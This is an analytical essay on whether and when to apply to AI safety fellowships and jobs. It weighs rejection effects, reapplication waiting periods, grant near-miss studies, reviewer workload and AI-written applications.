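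Applicants rarely learn much from rejection letters. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* covers letters from more than 20 organisations and found that many send everyone the same letter, however close they came to being accepted. Some do better. ML4Good, which runs introductory bootcamps, has seven versions of its letter for different kinds of applicants. MATS sent one person who reached the third stage long, personal comments on their work test, many of them generated by language models.

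Applicants who reach a late stage may still not learn why they were rejected. *Thank You For Your Time* surveyed 91 people seeking jobs in effective altruism in 2023 and interviewed 19 of them. Some interviewees had spent many hours on work tests without finding out why they failed. Those who asked for feedback mostly got compliments and still didn't know what to change.

But people can learn from the application work itself. One commenter on *Stop applying and get to work* said that work tests had improved their writing, brought useful feedback and shown them what different organisations were doing, but that this depends on getting past the first round. *Honest take on AI safety programs* is by an applicant who gained much more from applying. Almost every program rejected them, but they turned a SPAR mentor's work task into a paper for a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference,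 and their reading for a MARS application led to another workshop paper. Pivotal's £10 would be far too low for that applicant, though someone who keeps working on ideas after a rejection might have found good ones elsewhere.

The people who learn most from applying are therefore usually those who come close to getting in. For someone far below the standard, both p and I are near zero, and the best argument for applying is that the form takes only a couple of hours.

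### Applying now or waiting

A person who feels unready can apply now and keep studying, since applying takes little time. If they are rejected, they can apply again in a later round, which gives them two attempts instead of the one they would get by waiting.

Let p1 be the chance of an offer now and p2 the chance after more preparation. Suppose an early rejection cuts the later chance by a fraction d, so that it becomes p2 × (1 − d). Leaving out c and I, the chance of getting in on one of the two attempts is

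p1 + (1 − p1) × p2 × (1 − d)

while the chance for someone who waits is p2. Applying now is better as long as

d < 1 − (p2 − p1) / ((1 − p1) × p2)

An applicant might have a 2% chance of an offer now and an 8% chance later. If an early rejection does no harm, applying both times gives a total chance of 9.8%. If it halves the later chance, the total falls to 5.9%, and waiting is better. Applying both times and waiting are equally good when an early rejection reduces the later chance by about 23%.

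When both chances are small, the limit is roughly p1 divided by p2. Someone whose chance would rise only from 5% to 8% should apply now unless a rejection would cut the later chance by more than about 60%. For someone whose chance would rise from 0.5% to 8%, the limit is only about 6%. Applying before feeling ready is therefore much safer for people who underrate themselves than for people who are far from ready.

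The formula favors waiting in one respect, because it assumes that everyone who waits eventually applies. If a fifth of them never do, the chance for those who wait falls from 8% to 6.4%, and the limit in the first example rises from 23% to about 44%. And d can be negative if people learn something from the first attempt that improves the second.

Other things being equal, an estimate of d close to zero favours applying now, and a large one favours waiting. MATS says it routinely accepts people who have applied numerous times, so any harm there probably comes mainly from what applicants do after a rejection. If rejection led one in four people with those chances of 2% and 8% to give up instead of applying again, d would be 25%, already above the limit.

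## Whether an early rejection does harm

### Waiting periods and old applications

An employer can directly lower a rejected applicant's later chances by making them wait to reapply or by holding the old application against them. According to Anthropic's careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, people may reapply after 12 months, or sooner if their experience or skills have materially changed. Someone who finishes a substantial research project in the six months after a rejection can probably use that exception, but six months of more textbooks probably wouldn't be enough. Anthropic doesn't say there whether the rule also covers its fellowship.

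Google's *Apply for a job* requires applicants to wait 90 days before reapplying for the same job and limits them to three applications in any 30 days. They can't withdraw an application after submitting it. Google says people who reapply for technical jobs do best after gaining another 12 to 18 months of experience. Google DeepMind has its own recruiters, and its interview guide contains no rule on reapplying. But the guide sends applicants to Google's careers site, so they may face the same limits.

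OpenAI's *Interview guide* doesn't mention a waiting period either. However, in *Openai Residency 2026 Inquiry on Application*, a post on the company's forum, an applicant reported having to wait 180 days after applying for five jobs. The applicant had learned of the residency program only after using up all five applications. This is one person's account, but if it is right, the limit mainly hurts people who apply for many jobs at once, however well prepared they are.

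MATS lists no waiting period and no limit on repeat applications in its *Frequently asked questions*. In an older version, MATS encouraged people who did not get past Nanda's training phase to reapply for the next cohort. Returning applicants also do better than newcomers.

Anthropic states in a privacy notice that it keeps applicant records, but none of these organisations explains in its guidance for applicants whether reviewers see earlier rejections. People in the field are also working on a shared database of applicants. If it shows how close each person came to being accepted, it could help applicants who narrowly missed out find another program, but a weak early application might then count against someone at several organisations. For now, the only formal penalty these employers publish is a wait of three to twelve months before reapplying.

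### Giving up

Even when no rule is involved, rejection can do harm by making people stop trying. The job seeker who told others to stop applying and get to work saw competition grow over seven months of applications, and concluded in November 2025 that entry-level positions were now practically impossible for entry-level people to get. The job seeker's main complaint was that applicants practise looking competent when they could be practising the work. The job seeker also found that applying worsened feelings of being an impostor, because it kept attention on how one comes across.

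The essay recommends choosing a risk to reduce, finding people already working on it, and offering them specific help, unpaid at first. This sometimes works very well. One volunteer who helped competently with a collection of AI safety websites ended up running the organisation behind them.

The essay warns against making applications the main activity for months, which is a different mistake from sending one application too soon. The author doesn't object to applying when someone has good reason to expect an offer. The author doesn't favor long self-study either, and spent only about the first two months mainly reading.

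Some readers of the essay objected that unpaid work requires savings, and one recommended having at least six months' more living costs saved than the person plans to use. Another had seen people feel pressured to leave jobs or degrees even though their families would have suffered. The author had support from the EA Hotel, which offers free or cheap food and lodging to people working to improve the world, and most newcomers have nothing like that. Several readers preferred to keep a job and spend a few hours a week on projects.

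Policy work is especially hard to start alone. A newcomer without contacts or credentials can't simply begin lobbying, and may do damage by trying. The author replied that a first contribution can be as small as correcting mistakes on an organisation's website. That is safe enough, but it is very different from policy work, and someone who wants to do policy work probably still needs a fellowship or a junior job.

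### Evidence from research grants

One person's bad seven months can't show how often rejection makes people give up. Studies of research funding offer better evidence, because funders score every proposal and set a cutoff. Scientists just above and just below the cutoff should be very similar, so later differences between them probably come from the funding decision.

Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt used this method in 2018 on recent PhDs who had applied for Dutch early-career grants. Over the next eight years, narrow winners received more than twice as much research funding as narrow losers. Bol reports in *Inequality in science funding* (2018) that narrow winners from the 2000 to 2008 rounds were also 50% more likely to be professors at the start of 2018. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* attributes the funding gap partly to winners having more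 resources for further applications, and partly to losers who stopped competing. The second cause is the relevant one here, because those scientists were good enough to almost win. Bol suggested that funders contact narrow losers and encourage them to apply again.

Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, compared junior scientists who narrowly missed or narrowly won R01 grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) after applying between 1990 and 2005. The grants were worth $1.3 million over five years on average. The 623 near misses and 561 narrow winners did not differ measurably beforehand on any of 11 characteristics, including publications and citations. A near miss raised the chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system over the next ten years by an estimated 12.6 percentage points. Some of those who disappeared may have stayed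 in science with other funding.

The near misses who stayed did better than the winners. In the first five years, 16.1% of their papers were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers. This could be because rejection drove out the less able or less determined. To test that, Wang and colleagues removed enough narrow winners to make the drop-out rates equal, choosing those with the fewest highly cited papers and the most publications overall. Although this favoured the winners, the near misses still did better. So rejection does seem to have improved some people's work, though the researchers could not find out how. Changes of topic, collaborators or institution did not explain it.

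These two effects roughly cancel out across the group. Both groups published about the same number of papers per person, so 12.6 points fewer people with a 21% higher rate of highly cited papers would produce at most about 6% more such papers in total. This does not help those who left. The improvement may also be particular to this group. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, a study of British applicants, found that winners later received more research income, as in the Netherlands, but found no other overall difference in academic output.

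The Dutch and American studies compared rejected applicants with winners, who had a large grant to keep them in research. Someone deciding whether to apply for an AI safety role needs to know how rejected applicants do compared with similar people who never applied, and neither of those groups has a grant. Part of the 12.6 points probably reflects the help that winners got, so the harm from rejection itself is likely smaller.

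Even at face value, the figure would not usually be a reason to wait. It would mean that an early rejection cuts the later chance by a fraction, d, of about 13% if everyone would otherwise have stayed, or 18% if 70% would have. Both values are below the limit of about 23% for an applicant whose chance would rise from 2% to 8%, but well above the 6% limit for someone who would start from 0.5%.

It is also unclear how far the results apply to beginners. Wang and colleagues write that they can't yet say whether their findings hold far beyond near misses, and they warn that a setback can make people stronger only if it doesn't end their career. Their applicants had years of training and a research record. A beginner far below MATS's standard has invested much less in the field and may leave it more readily. But the beginner has lost only a couple of hours on a form, not a million-dollar grant,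 and so may be less discouraged. Nobody seems to have followed rejected fellowship applicants to see which happens more often.

### Who is most likely to stay away

Rejection can discourage some people more than others. *Leaning Out* (Brands and Fernandez-Mateo, 2017) found that after an employer turned them down for an executive job, women were less likely than men to consider another job there. Bustle's *Fewer women apply for executive level positions than men* reports that rejection put men off too, but that the effect was 1.5 times as strong in women.

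Brands and Fernandez-Mateo attribute this to doubts about belonging. Women are a minority in senior roles, so a rejection can make them wonder whether people like them are welcome there. London Business School's *How to stop women leaning out* points out that men have seldom faced negative stereotypes about leadership, and they are less likely to read a rejection that way.

Executives are even less like beginners than grant applicants are, but a later study of gender and job applications covered IT and programming, which are closer to technical AI safety. Yang, one of the researchers, told Knowledge at Wharton that rejection can greatly discourage people and change how they look for work, and that the results should apply to any male-dominated field.

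The same explanation may well fit other people who doubt that they belong, such as career changers and people without a well-known university on their CV. This is a problem for the advice to apply before feeling ready. If the people who underrate themselves also take rejection hardest, some of them will see the first one as confirmation that they don't belong and never learn that they were wrong.

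### What a rejection tells people

Such people often can't tell what a rejection meant, though knowing would help them. Eighteen professionals who were trying to enter AI safety, with an average of 15 years of experience, described their search in interviews in 2026. Seven organisation leaders and recruiters were also interviewed. Many of the professionals had heard little or nothing about why they failed, and could not tell whether they lacked a skill, had described their experience badly or had applied at the wrong time. Nine did not know which qualifications or achievements employers wanted. One was advised to show initiative by building something, but nobody could say what kind of project would count.

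Some applicants had put in a lot of work by that point. One went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team, including two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews and a work trial. Another spent weeks on applications and tests, only to find that the final interviewer was not familiar with their earlier submission.

Most of these professionals came forward after an earlier article about hiring problems in the field, so people with bad experiences are probably overrepresented. Their difficulties are also poor evidence for studying longer, because they already had skills that employers say they want, and they would not have learned from another year of courses how reviewers were reading their CVs.

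A few weeks of the right reading might have helped some rejected applicants, though. Lateral Workshop, a three-day program for experienced professionals moving into AI safety, received more than 700 applications for its first cohort. Jacob, one of its organisers, wrote in public advice to those it rejected that most of them had not absorbed the field's priorities, and that the workshop interviewed nearly everyone who could explain those priorities clearly. He didn't think learning them would take too long, and he recommended Beard's guide. He also admitted that the reviewers had surely misjudged a few people.

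Some of these applicants had therefore applied too early, but a short delay would have fixed the problem. According to one organiser in the field, BlueDot has also often rejected otherwise promising people because of a poor application, and many of them got in on their third attempt.

Even strong applicants are often rejected. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes a fellow who failed to get into Astra and OpenAI's own safety fellowship, then failed to get into eight of the nine MATS streams on the list, and joined the ninth, an OpenAI stream. The fellow would have been wrong to conclude from the first two rejections that they should stop applying.

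The comparison of more than 20 rejection letters came with a proposal for making them more useful. Its author wants programs to distinguish four kinds of rejected applicants:

- near misses, who would have been a good fit if there had been room
- people who need more skills or background knowledge, who should hear about an easier program
- people who applied for the wrong kind of work, such as technical research when policy would suit them better
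- long shots, who might not be a good fit even with more training

Most programs now tell all of these people to reapply next time, which is good advice for near misses but not for many of the others. Some programs already do more for near misses. Lateral Workshop sends its top rejected applicants a separate letter, and the Horizon Career Accelerator, which helps people into AI policy, invites its top rejected applicants to an expenses-paid workshop in Washington.

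The proposal is based on the author's experience and conversations with colleagues, and no program seems to have tested whether a better rejection letter keeps more people in the field. But trying it would take little effort, and the case for telling near misses how close they came is strong, because a single sentence could stop a good applicant from giving up. Telling long shots the truth is harder, because reviewers who have read only a short form may be wrong about them. One reader of the proposal also mentioned that detailed feedback can create legal risks for employers in some countries. Anthropic gives no feedback on CVs or interviews.

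### The burden on reviewers

Each additional application also takes up reviewers' time. One organisation in the 2026 interviews received 670 applications for a special projects post. Estimates of review time per applicant ranged from 30 seconds for a CV to about five minutes. At five minutes each, 670 applications take about 56 hours. If the organisation has only 20 hours to spare, each applicant gets less than two minutes, and reviewers will probably misjudge more applicants.

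This gives some reason to doubt Aird and Akash's 2022 guess that employers would gladly hear from someone with a 2% chance of being a great fit and a 10% chance of accepting. If those two chances are independent, one in 500 such applications produces a great hire, and an employer who spends five minutes on each would read for about 42 hours per great hire. Many employers would accept a week of reading for that, although interviews and work tests would add to the time. But if applicants had a 0.1% chance of being a great fit, the reading alone would take more than 800 hours. So the guess still looks reasonable for people who really have a 2% chance, but not for people far below the standard.

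Applicants usually don't know which group they are in, and organisations do little to help them find out. Anthropic encourages people to apply for its fellowship even if they do not meet every qualification. The job seeker who gave up on applications thinks such invitations are misleading when inexperienced applicants have less than a 1% chance, and wants organisations to publish past applicant numbers and shorten the first form so that it takes under 15 minutes. Both changes would also help reviewers, who would get fewer hopeless applications and could read each one faster.

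Long shots also depend more than other applicants on careful reading. A reviewer can recognise a conventional CV in 30 seconds, but may need several minutes to notice an unusual strength. Other long shots may therefore lose the most as applications multiply and reviewers have less time for each one.

AI has made this worse by making plausible applications easy to produce. MATS's *B7 — Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that a detection tool flagged at least one answer as AI-written for 772 of 2,104 applicants (37%) in summer 2026. The tool makes mistakes, especially with people who use AI to edit writing in a second language. Recruiters in the interviews also described CVs that matched the job description too perfectly to be genuine, and one had spoken with applicants who could not discuss the experience listed on their CVs.

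The MATS analysis considers automatically rejecting applications below a fixed score so that reviewers spend no time on weak ones. That would reduce the harm a premature application does to others, but more applications with little chance of success would be rejected without a human reading them.

AI-written applications don't seem to help the people who send them. At MATS, streams ranked 5.1% of applicants whose explanation of their preferred research the tool flagged as AI-written, compared with 9.7% of those whose explanation it judged human. This may be because weaker applicants rely on AI more. But Jacob saw the same pattern at Lateral Workshop, and thought AI text made good applications seem more average because their reasoning sounded like everyone else's. MATS now bans language models from every part of the application unless a test explicitly allows them, and may disqualify people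 who use them. Anthropic is more permissive. *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) asks applicants to write a first draft themselves and then use Claude to refine it.
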